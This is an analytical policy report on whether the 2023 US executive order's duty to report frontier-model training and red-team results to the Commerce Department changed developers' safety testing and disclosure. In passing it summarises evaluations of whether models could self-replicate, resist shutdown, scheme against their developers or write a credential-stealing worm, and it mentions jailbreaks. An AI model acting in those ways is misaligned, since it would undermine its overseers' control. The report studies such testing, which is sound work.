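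Counting by release date also misses some developers the duty covered, because models are trained before they are released. If xAI had 200,000 H100s for all of Grok 3's training and ran them at 30 percent of their 16-bit peak, performing 4.6 × 10^26 operations would have taken about 90 days. A model released in February 2025 would then have been in training by the end of November 2024 at the latest. With fewer chips, xAI would have had to start earlier. Grok 3's training was therefore very probably "ongoing or planned" while the duty was in force.

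xAI is an important case for judging the reporting duty. It had not signed the July 2023 commitments, so those commitments explain its conduct less easily than they explain OpenAI's or Google's, although xAI did sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Officials did not name the companies that answered the survey, and we don't know whether xAI was one of them.

### BIS's own count

In its September 2024 notice, BIS put the number of covered companies at zero to 15 and said that the threshold exceeded virtually all models in use. That remark is weaker confirmation of Epoch AI's estimates than an independent finding would be, because BIS cited an April 2024 article by Epoch AI researchers. BIS had survey answers by then, but it may have relied on public research to avoid revealing confidential information. The same caution might explain why its range started at zero even though xAI switched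 on a cluster that September that arguably met the reporting threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still described models trained on 10^26 operations as "the next generation" in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule published five days before the revocation that ended the reporting duty. BIS also said that no model with publicly available weights was known to exceed that level.

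A lower threshold would have covered many more models. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level by mid-2025. Epoch AI's median projection was that about 30 models would exceed the US threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, but the US order lasted less than 15 months.

### How companies could have test results to report

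In October 2024, the White House said that developers had reported red-team results. This is compatible with BIS's remark about models in use, because the reporting duty also covered companies that were training or planning larger models.

The order applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, and BIS sent the January 2024 survey to both groups. The order's wording was slightly inconsistent, since the interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A literal reading would have excluded unfinished models and made the requirement to report planned training almost pointless. BIS's proposed rule avoided this by asking about runs planned for the next six months.

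Planned models explain the reports of training plans, but they explain the red-team results less well, because the order asked for results from any "developed" model. A company can test a partly trained model, but its most complete results in 2024 would usually have come from finished models such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were probably below the threshold.

Companies may have told BIS about models below the threshold of 10^26 operations, because the order defined dual-use foundation models by their size and abilities, without mentioning that number. BIS could have used the threshold to decide which companies had to answer, and then asked them about all their models that met the definition. BIS also read the order as requiring owners of large clusters to report on models and tests if they were developing dual-use foundation models.

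No public document confirms that companies reported on smaller models. If they did, the survey could have influenced the testing of models well below the threshold. But a company that wanted to tell BIS as little as possible would have had a credible legal argument for leaving those models out.

### Whether developers stayed below the threshold on purpose

A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could have stopped training just short of 10^26 operations. If several had done so, we would expect models to bunch at around 9 × 10^25, with few just above the threshold. Companies could also have built computing clusters just below the reporting threshold or, under the order's original definition, divided their chips between data centers. They could also have split training into stages and treated each as a separate run, since the proposed rule left unclear whether to add them together.

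*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) treats Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-4o as the largest of 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25. It also notes that the computing power used for frontier models had been growing by four to five times a year. At that rate, the largest model of 2024 would have used at least 2 × 10^26 operations. The gap looks suspicious at first because growth apparently stalled below the threshold in the one full calendar year that the order was in force.

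A desire to avoid reporting doesn't explain this well, because a developer trying to stay under 10^26 operations had no reason to stop at less than half that. Llama 3.1 405B is the best evidence, since Meta published the figures needed to calculate its training compute and we don't have to estimate it from test scores. Meta could have more than doubled that compute without having to report the model.

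A shortage of large clusters explains the stall better. At the speed SemiAnalysis describes, the cluster that trained GPT-4 would have needed well over a year to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. xAI's 100,000-chip cluster started running only in September 2024. Five months later xAI released Grok 3, which was trained with more than four times the threshold amount of computation, so xAI clearly did not limit the model's training to avoid a report.

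The estimates are too imprecise to show whether other developers kept models just below the threshold. With an average error, a model that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.3 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26, which would hide any grouping just below the threshold. There were also very few models of this size. In a caveat to their forecast, Kumar and Manning suggest that the EU's AI Act and the US export-control rule could make companies less willing to release models above their thresholds, but they give no example. Neither they nor Epoch AI set out to look for avoidance.

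BIS was in a better position to detect whether a company had scaled back a planned training run. If the company had first reported a run above 10^26 operations, BIS would have had a record of both the plan and the reduction, provided that it asked for an update.

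## Red-teaming and safety policies before and after October 2023

Developers reported to Commerce confidentially, but they also described their safety testing in public, both before and after Biden signed the order. If the reporting duty changed what they tested for, the 2024 documents should include tests that are missing from the 2023 ones and that companies had no other clear reason to add. OpenAI and Anthropic offer the closest comparison because each described its testing of a leading model in both years.

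### Testing in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). That was 14 months before the order and almost a year before the July 2023 commitments. More than 50 experts took part, from fields including biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear weapons. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with some of the safeguards in place. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that the company had already used outside testers for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

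The GPT-4 testers covered all four of the dangers that section 4.2(a) later listed:

- **Biological weapons.** Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, and OpenAI judged that it would help people without scientific training the most. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.
- **Software vulnerabilities and exploits.** Cybersecurity experts whom OpenAI hired found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.
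- **Influencing events through software or tools.** A tester connected GPT-4 to a chemical database, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking suppliers' catalogs. With these, it found purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug. The tester then tried to buy one, since the same method might work for a dangerous compound.
- **Self-replication.** The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, gave GPT-4 the ability to run code and delegate work to copies of itself. It then examined whether the model could earn money, set up more copies and protect itself from being shut down. GPT-4 was ineffective at this.

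In its test, ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task or use the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

Anthropic concentrated on biology. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023), published five days after the July commitments, reports that the company had spent over 150 hours in the previous six months testing its model with biosecurity experts, so the work must have begun around January 2023. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public version. They found that the model sometimes produced expert-level information that could help someone misuse biology, and Anthropic changed the model's training and added filters in response.

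Anthropic's *Claude 2*, the model's July 11, 2023 announcement, describes a more routine check, in which an automated test ran a large set of harmful prompts and staff regularly reviewed the results by hand. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reports that Anthropic also tried 328 harmful prompts on Claude 2, including "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that people had posted online.

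Meta took a different approach with Llama 2, released the same month. *Llama 2* (2023) describes red-teaming by more than 350 employees, contract workers and outside vendors, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. Meta also tested whether the model could help someone produce weapons. It repeated the red-teaming over several months and tracked how many of the prompts that had produced bad answers from earlier versions still did in later ones. The paper describes no test for self-replication.

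### The same questions for five models

The Claude 2 column combines the launch announcement with the biology project, and "not described" there means not described in those two documents. "Acting through tools" refers to the order's third danger, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events.

| Question | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3 (March 2024) | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
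|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | OpenAI, outside experts, ARC | Anthropic, biosecurity experts | Employees, contractors, vendors | Anthropic, with expert advisers | OpenAI, outside experts, METR, Apollo Research |
| How many outside testers? | More than 50 | No total given | Over 350 people, including employees | No total given | More than 100 |
| Biological weapons? | Yes | Yes | Yes, among weapons tests | Yes | Yes |
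| Cyberattacks? | Yes | Not described | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting through tools? | Yes | Not described | Not described | Yes | Yes |
| Self-replication? | Yes | By ARC, date unclear | Not described | Yes | Yes |
| Tested before safeguards? | Yes | Yes, for biology | Early versions; safeguards unclear | Yes, on a version that refused less | Yes, on early and research-only versions |
| What did the company publish? | Findings and examples, few scores on the four dangers | General findings, with sensitive details withheld | Methods and lessons | Tasks, thresholds and some results | Tasks and scores |

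Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* confirms that ARC evaluated the company's systems for the ability to gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. But the statement is undated and mentions a post from October 2023, so it can't establish that the evaluation took place before the order.

### How far the order followed existing practice

The GPT-4 report covered all four dangers seven months before the order. This is strong evidence that the government chose subjects that at least one leading developer already tested. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, since neither Anthropic nor Meta described tests for all four in July 2023.

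The wording of the rules also suggests that officials borrowed from developers. OpenAI's GPT-4 report used a phrase from earlier research to define red-teaming as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated red teams that think like attackers. BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, most often by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods. The definitions are too similar to be a coincidence, although officials could have taken the phrase from the earlier research rather than OpenAI.

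Companies also influenced the July commitments, from which the order's list of dangers seems to derive. In its July 2023 account of the biology project, Anthropic said it had advocated for the commitments as well as joining them. It had by then been testing for biological risks for about six months, so for Anthropic, at least, testing came before both the commitments and the order.

Anthropic was also already sharing some of its findings with government and other AI laboratories and briefing them on the details, according to the same account. Officials therefore knew something about Anthropic's biological-risk tests before the reporting duty made such disclosure compulsory and extended it to companies that might have been less forthcoming.

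This does not prove that the testing would have continued without the reporting duty. The 2024 reports show whether companies continued their early work and what they added.

### What was new in 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, about five weeks after BIS issued its survey. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* describes several rounds of testing, some on versions from earlier in training, so some of that work probably came before the survey. Anthropic ran all of the tests for catastrophic risk on a version of Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, that it had made less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

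The biggest change from the 2023 posts was that Anthropic now published, for each danger, the result that would have caused concern:

- For biology, it compared people using Claude 3 with people using only Google. The warning level was a 25 percent gain in accuracy for non-experts on questions relevant to biological weapons. A 25 percent jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of biology questions would also have counted.
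- For cyberattacks, the model would have had to succeed at least once in five attempts in two of six categories of expert-level work, and security researchers would have had to find the successful attempts convincing.
- For self-replication, it would have had to pass at least half of a set of tasks, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts at each. One task was to write a worm that could steal access keys and spread across a network.

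Claude 3 stayed below all three levels. People using a version without safeguards did slightly better on the biology questions than people with only internet search, and worked faster. The model failed at least three of the five self-replication tasks. Anthropic cautioned that its methods might have missed some of what the model could do.

Anthropic had planned the comparison with Google before the order. In July 2023 it described measuring how much a model speeds up harmful work, compared with a search engine, as a very important experiment to run repeatedly. The order might seem to have prompted the comparison because this kind of trial measures exactly what the BIS rule covers, "lowering the barrier to entry" for biological weapons. The self-replication tasks also predate the order, since Anthropic took them from the first version of its safety policy, published in September 2023.

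GPT-4o is a better test of the survey's influence because outside red-teaming began in early March 2024, after BIS had sent out its questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes over 100 outside testers from 29 countries, about twice as many as tested GPT-4. They worked in four phases. In the first, 10 people tested early versions of the model, and in the last, 65 people used it through OpenAI's iPhone app.

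OpenAI also measured the four dangers more systematically than it had for GPT-4. In the biology test, it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o or with a research version trained not to refuse. For cyberattacks, it gave GPT-4o 172 "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. With ten attempts at each, the model solved 19 percent of the high-school problems, none of the college ones and 1 percent of the professional ones. It completed none of the self-replication tasks in 100 trials, though it managed some of the steps.

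These tests improve on the earlier methods. Counting successes on a fixed set of problems lets evaluators compare one model with the next, which they cannot do reliably from an expert's written impressions. But the tests cover dangers that OpenAI had already examined in GPT-4, and the biology trial is a more rigorous version of the earlier comparison with search engines.

The order might have influenced testing without safeguards, but the practice began earlier. Under the definition in the Federal Register notice, a model could qualify as a dual-use foundation model even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent misuse, so a developer that wanted to know whether its model qualified had a reason to test it with the refusals removed. Both companies did so in 2024, with versions of their models made for the purpose. However, GPT-4's testers had already used early versions in 2022 and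 2023, and Anthropic's biology experts had worked without the public safeguards. The 2024 versions therefore look more like an improvement to an existing practice than a response to the legal definition.

### Where testing did not improve

Outside testing of OpenAI's models for self-replication and related dangers arguably got weaker while the duty was in force. ARC tested GPT-4 for self-replication before OpenAI released it, but METR and Apollo Research checked GPT-4o for related dangers only after OpenAI had launched the text version.

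METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's evaluation team, gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and other areas, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo tested for the abilities a model would need to scheme against its developers, and judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI, which had run its own autonomy tests before the launch, described this work as an additional layer of validation. The reporting duty also had no provisions on outside testers. Even so, the change is hard to reconcile with the idea that the duty made testing stricter in every respect.

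A year after the July commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that neither Meta nor Microsoft appeared to test its models for self-replication. The article drew on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test specifically for self-replication, but said it did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be considered a precursor.

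Six months after the BIS survey, Meta still had no specific test for a danger named in both its July pledge and the order. This is some of the best public evidence on the reporting duty, because the order's list went beyond Meta's existing practice, and that practice did not change. This is consistent with section 4.2(a), which did not require companies to test.

Llama 3.1 405B, however, fell well short of the computing threshold, so Meta may have believed that the duty did not apply. Microsoft's case is less certain than Meta's, because Transformer could report only that Microsoft did not appear to have run the test, and the company may have run it privately.

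### Rising abilities and selective publication

Developers would probably have tested more in 2024 without government involvement, because their models could do more. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, so OpenAI had to check for problems that a text model does not have, such as imitating a user's voice or identifying a stranger from a recording. Testers found rare cases in which the model unintentionally copied the voice of the person speaking to it. Much of the outside red-teaming dealt with speech, so the increase from about 50 testers to over 100 is weak evidence that OpenAI looked harder for the dangers in the order.

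The same applies to self-replication and cyberattacks. Anthropic had warned in July 2023 that the biological risks were small but growing fast, and that giving models access to tools could increase them. A developer that believed this would have planned more demanding tests for its next model whatever Commerce did. We would want to compare how one company tested two equally capable models, one under the duty and one not, to separate the effect of the duty from the effect of better models. No such pair exists, and the comparison we have covers only five models from three companies, so one unusual launch can distort it.

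Published reports also include only what companies chose to disclose. Anthropic withheld the details of its 2023 biology findings because they were sensitive. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the tests. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, complained to Transformer that "we don't know exactly what they are testing for". A company may have tested for a danger in 2023 without reporting it, so a test that seems to start in 2024 could be older.

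This problem is worse because the amount that companies published was changing. The 2024 reports on Claude 3 and GPT-4o give more scores and thresholds for dangerous abilities than the 2023 documents did, which could make testing look as if it improved more than it had. The July commitments, in which companies promised public reports, are a more likely cause of the added detail than the reporting duty. Anthropic promised a model card with every future release in *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when the Claude 2 model card was still its most recent. The duty may have helped indirectly, because a company that has compiled its results for BIS can publish some of them with little extra work, but neither company gave this as a reason.

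### When companies adopted safety policies

Between 2023 and 2025, leading developers also published safety policies setting out which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. These policies could have changed behavior more than the reporting duty did. Under OpenAI's policy, for instance, the company would not deploy a model that reached a "high" level of risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium", whereas Section 4.2(a) contained no such rule.

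| Developer | Policy published | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before the order |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | After the order, before the survey |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | After the survey, days before the Seoul summit |
| Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | February 2025 | After the duty ended |

Anthropic published its policy before Biden signed the order, so the policy cannot have been a response to the order's text, although the company might have been preparing for regulation in general. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic said the policy was intended to "encourage rather than substitute for regulation". It also said the policy overlapped substantially with its White House commitments, the order's red-teaming guidance and guidance published alongside the UK's AI summit. It mentioned the order only to note this overlap, and did not mention the duty to report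 to Commerce.

According to the same document, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for biological, cyber and self-replication risks because the policy required regular risk assessments. The documented reason for these tests therefore predates the order.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge from the dates alone. It published its Preparedness Framework seven weeks after the order. The framework covers four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. These look similar to the four dangers in the order. But OpenAI had named essentially the same categories on October 26, 2023, four days before Biden signed the order, when it announced the team that would develop the policy. OpenAI had already chosen its direction by then, although it may have known roughly what the order would contain.

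OpenAI cited its own commitment to safety and its voluntary commitments to the White House as its reasons for publishing the GPT-4o system card, which includes the results of tests under the framework. It did not cite the order. The omission is meaningful because the order had been in force for nine months and OpenAI could have mentioned it without revealing anything confidential. But it is not conclusive, because a company may prefer to present safety work as its own choice, and a public report on a model is a natural place to refer to a pledge about public reports.

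Of the first three policies, only Google DeepMind's appeared after the January survey, so the survey could have influenced it. The Seoul summit is a more obvious explanation for the timing. Google DeepMind published the policy on May 17, 2024, and four days later Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers promised to explain how they would assess severe risks, to set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and to publish their policies before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

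METR lists eight companies that have published such policies: the three above, Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The last five all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the French summit and the month after Trump revoked the order. They presumably drafted much of the text in 2024, while the duty was in force, but they kept to the voluntary deadline they had accepted in Seoul. If the duty had been their main reason for writing a policy, we would expect at least some of them to have published earlier, or to have dropped the work once the duty ended.

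## Studies that score companies on their public disclosures

The reports on GPT-4, Claude 3 and the other models compared above come from only three companies. Researchers have also scored much larger groups of developers against fixed lists of questions, which makes it easier to compare companies and, in one case, years. But they scored public disclosures, while the reports companies made under the federal duty were confidential.

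### Sixteen companies and their pledges

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of the July 2023 commitments. They scored all 16 signers on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges. The red-teaming pledge, for example, became three indicators: whether a company red-teamed its models internally, whether it used outside experts, and whether the testing covered every danger the pledge named. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Wang and colleagues ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control the evidence used to judge it.

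The researchers began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, model cards and blog posts, and used an AI search service to find more. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the model that was the company's flagship at the end of 2024. The scores cover only what companies had published by December 31, 2024, 20 days before Trump revoked the order and ended the reporting duty.

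Two authors independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50 percent of the time, so this agreement is moderate. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague pledges, such as companies' promises to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what that involved.

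The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3 percent. Adjacent companies in the top four were one indicator, or 3.3 percentage points, apart, so changing one judgment could have tied two of them. Disagreements of that kind can't explain the much larger gap between the top four and Apple.

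These figures come from the results section of the version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025. The average is 54 percent in that version's abstract and 52 percent in the abstract on the publisher's website. The differences are too small to matter here.

A larger discrepancy affects the average score for the security of model weights, which is 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks on all three security indicators in the detailed scores by default, because the authors did not believe it developed frontier models. The average is 22.9 percent with those marks and 17 percent if Palantir is counted as zero, as it is when the paper lists 11 companies with no marks for security. The lower figure better describes what companies had disclosed, since Palantir received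 its marks without publishing any evidence of how it protected weights.

Points given by default also raise the overall scores. Companies that did not make audio or image models received all four points for watermarking because the pledge did not apply to them, and Apple's total score was four points.

### Early signers and large developers

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the pledges better, but they did not test this. If they are right, it would support the view that the July commitments mostly described what leading developers were already doing.

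The scores also differ sharply by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. This gap is consistent with the reporting duty improving conduct, but doesn't prove that it did. The six members were among the companies most likely to train a model above the computing threshold, and so to be covered by the duty, while companies such as Adobe and Salesforce were not.

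However, the six companies had also signed the pledges first, had larger safety teams, and faced more public attention than most of the others. We would expect them to score higher even if Biden had never signed the order. To separate these explanations, we would need scores for the same companies from before October 2023, but Wang and colleagues scored them only once. They also left out xAI, which had not signed the pledges and would have been a useful comparison.

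### The indicators closest to the reporting duty

Most of the 30 indicators cover subjects that have little to do with section 4.2(a), such as watermarks, child safety and education programs. Seven concern either matters that developers had to report to Commerce or sharing information with government. The table shows how many of the 16 companies earned each point, leaving out Palantir's default marks.

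| Indicator | Companies credited |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| Outside red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the dangers in the pledge | 2 |
| Cybersecurity for model weights | 4 |
| Program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Access to weights limited to staff who need it | 3 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |

Companies earned 27 of a possible 112 points on these indicators, or 24 percent, which is less than half their average across all 30. After 11 months of mandatory reporting, they scored worst on the subjects they had to report. This is not strong evidence that the duty achieved little, because companies also have good reasons to keep these subjects private. A developer that described its security in full to Commerce and published nothing would have scored zero for security.

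Some of the red-teaming points depended heavily on documents. Cohere earned the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. Microsoft did not, because it had written about building up outside testing without making clear whether outside experts had tested its models. Microsoft could well have done more outside testing than Cohere and still received the lower mark.

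The third indicator in the table is more informative. Fourteen months after the order, only OpenAI and Anthropic, of the six largest developers in the study, had published evidence of red-teaming that covered the full list of dangers in the pledge. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for self-replication or for the effects of tool use. Google's report on its Gemini models did not cover tool use, and Microsoft's testing framework did not include self-replication. Self-replication and tool use were two of the four subjects on which section 4.2(a) called for test results.

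That fits Meta's admission to Transformer in July 2024 that it did not test specifically for self-replication, and suggests little had changed by December. It is reasonable evidence that the duty did not push all the leading developers to adopt the same tests. It is weaker evidence about any one company, which might have run a test without publishing it. The choice of model also matters, because Wang and colleagues assessed Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model far below the computing threshold, which Microsoft had less reason to test for extreme dangers.

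### Why confidential reports earned no credit

The last indicator in the table, sharing non-public information with government, is the closest to the reporting duty because section 4.2(a) required such sharing. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had signed agreements giving the AI Safety Institute access to their models. The other 14 companies scored zero.

To earn the point for information sharing, a company had to share something privately and then disclose publicly that it had done so. Meta argued that it had met the pledge by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that went beyond public disclosures. They also decided that testimony to Congress and government contracts were not enough.

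The reports to Commerce met only the first half of this test. A developer could have sent BIS detailed results from testing its models for biological-weapons risks in early 2024 and received the same score as a company that had sent nothing. The White House's October 2024 announcement about the reports could not raise a company's score either, because Wang and colleagues used only companies' own documents.

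The Defense Production Act restricts what officials may disclose, so a company could presumably have announced that it had completed the survey. Evidently no company said enough about it to earn the point. A company would have gained little from an announcement, and it might have invited questions about what the company had reported. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may also have lacked the authority to disclose what they had shared with governments.

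The count of two companies is therefore a minimum. It seems likely that at least one other signer gave the government non-public information about its models, since Google, Meta and Microsoft would all have been obvious recipients of the BIS survey.

This result does not show whether the duty increased information sharing. The two companies that received credit earned it through voluntary agreements, so their scores are not evidence that the duty succeeded.

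One information-sharing point does show a possible effect of federal policy. All 16 companies received credit for joining a forum on safety standards, because all had joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium, which NIST established. No company could have joined when the first seven signed the pledges, because neither the institute nor the consortium existed yet. Joining was a real change in conduct that followed from the government's wider AI program, but it requires little of a company, and the study found no evidence that members used the consortium to share non-public information about risks.

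### Two reviews from July 2024

For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review instead asked the seven original signers what they had done to meet each pledge. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her article found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence that companies had shared information, encouraged outsiders to report flaws or reported publicly on their models.

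Surveying companies directly can uncover unpublished work that the later study could miss. But the companies had an interest in describing themselves as compliant, and they gave only brief answers. The survey also took place six months after BIS sent out its questions, and there is no similar survey from 2023 to compare it with. The red-teaming it found could have begun before the pledges, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did.

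Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's. This makes the general pattern more credible, because one study relied on companies' answers and the other on their documents. Neither could show what companies had sent to Commerce unless the companies chose to mention it.

Transformer reported similar findings that month, but its article shows how much a score can depend on the standard. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, often in a weak form. He criticized OpenAI for excluding problems with its models from its "bug bounty", a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both available points for bounties. OpenAI may have improved the program between July and December, or the two assessments may have been based on different standards. Stein-Perlman said the pledge was so vague that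 a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied.

### A transparency index from before and after the order

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a more promising test of the reporting duty because researchers have repeated it. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products rely on. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the pledge study, also worked on the index, and the two projects use similar methods.

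*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, appeared in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) followed in May 2024, four months after BIS issued its survey. The third edition came out in December 2025, almost 11 months after the duty ended.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of information | Questions |
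|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted their own reports | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered information on six | Revised 100 |

The average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions and then fell by 17 after Trump revoked the order. Both changes have better explanations than the reporting duty, although we would expect the same pattern if the duty had made companies more open.

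### Why the score rose in 2024

In 2023 the researchers searched for information themselves, scored each company and let it object. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports addressing all 100 indicators, then published the reports. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the rise in the average score to this change in method. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only four points higher than in 2023.

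The group of companies also changed. Cohere and Inflection dropped out, and six companies joined: Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer. The researchers had contacted 19 developers and scored the 14 that submitted reports. A company that expects to do badly has less reason to take part, so this selection probably raised the average. Meta, which had the highest score in 2023, gained only six points.

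In these reports, several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. The reporting duty could have helped them do so, because any developer near the federal threshold needed to calculate that figure. But one of these companies, AI21 Labs, reported 6 × 10^23 operations, which is 0.6 percent of the threshold. Wan and colleagues single out AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer as companies that earned about half of their points from new disclosures. None of the three developed the largest models, so it is hard to see why a federal survey aimed at the companies that did would have made these three more open.

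The subjects of the new disclosures also suggest that the duty did not cause the rise. Apart from computing power, they were mostly the use of human workers to create training data and companies' rules for users, neither of which Section 4.2(a) covered. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports gains of six to seven points in each of the index's three areas (the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release). If the duty had caused the rise, we would expect a larger gain on the risks and safety tests that companies had to describe to Commerce.

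The 2024 edition attributed companies' increased transparency to the index itself, together with other interventions. The researchers had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. A company that received a poor score in October could see which disclosures would improve it, and the researchers spent several months discussing those disclosures with companies. The reporting duty, by contrast, did not require companies to make anything public.

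### Why the later fall is also hard to interpret

The 2025 average was 40.69, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives it as 40 and warns readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing it with the 2024 figure. The researchers had rewritten the indicators for the first time, adding questions on subjects such as how companies acquire data and requiring more useful detail for some of the old points. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

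Four companies also entered the index for the first time. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 49, so their entry accounts for roughly half of the fall. xAI was probably training a model above the federal threshold while the duty was in force, but it has no score from 2023 or 2024, so we cannot tell whether it had become less open.

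The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM. Anthropic and Mistral had prepared their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to gather the information in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports, so lower participation would reduce the average score even if what companies ordinarily publish had stayed the same.

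The best comparison is among the companies that the researchers scored every year, which include five of the seven original signers of the July 2023 commitments. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. These declines varied so much that a single cause, such as the end of a rule that had applied to all five companies, does not explain them very well. Mistral had the largest fall in the index, 37 points, and as a French company it was unlikely to have received a survey about the US defense industrial base. IBM and Writer improved substantially.

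Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less, not from revised questions. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The end of the reporting duty does not explain these changes well, because federal rules had never required either disclosure. At most, the revocation could have contributed to a political climate in which companies felt less pressure to be open.

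The 2025 edition includes a question about whether developers coordinate evaluations with government bodies after release. The researchers added it after the duty had ended, so it has no earlier score for comparison.

### The missing comparison

Both projects measure disclosure, which can change without any change in conduct. A company can gain points by disclosing a test it has run for years, or lose them by deleting an old web page. Regularly scoring the same companies on the same questions, and letting auditors inspect the supporting evidence in private, could partly solve this problem. Even then, the scores would show when conduct changed but not why, because many possible causes arose within months of one another in 2023 and 2024.

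Anthropic has come closer to what is needed by publishing a page that lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken to meet them. Wang and colleagues praise the page as a model for other companies. It shows how one red-teaming program can satisfy the White House pledges, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments at once. Because the same program meets all three, we cannot tell from the page which of them, if any, caused Anthropic to run it.

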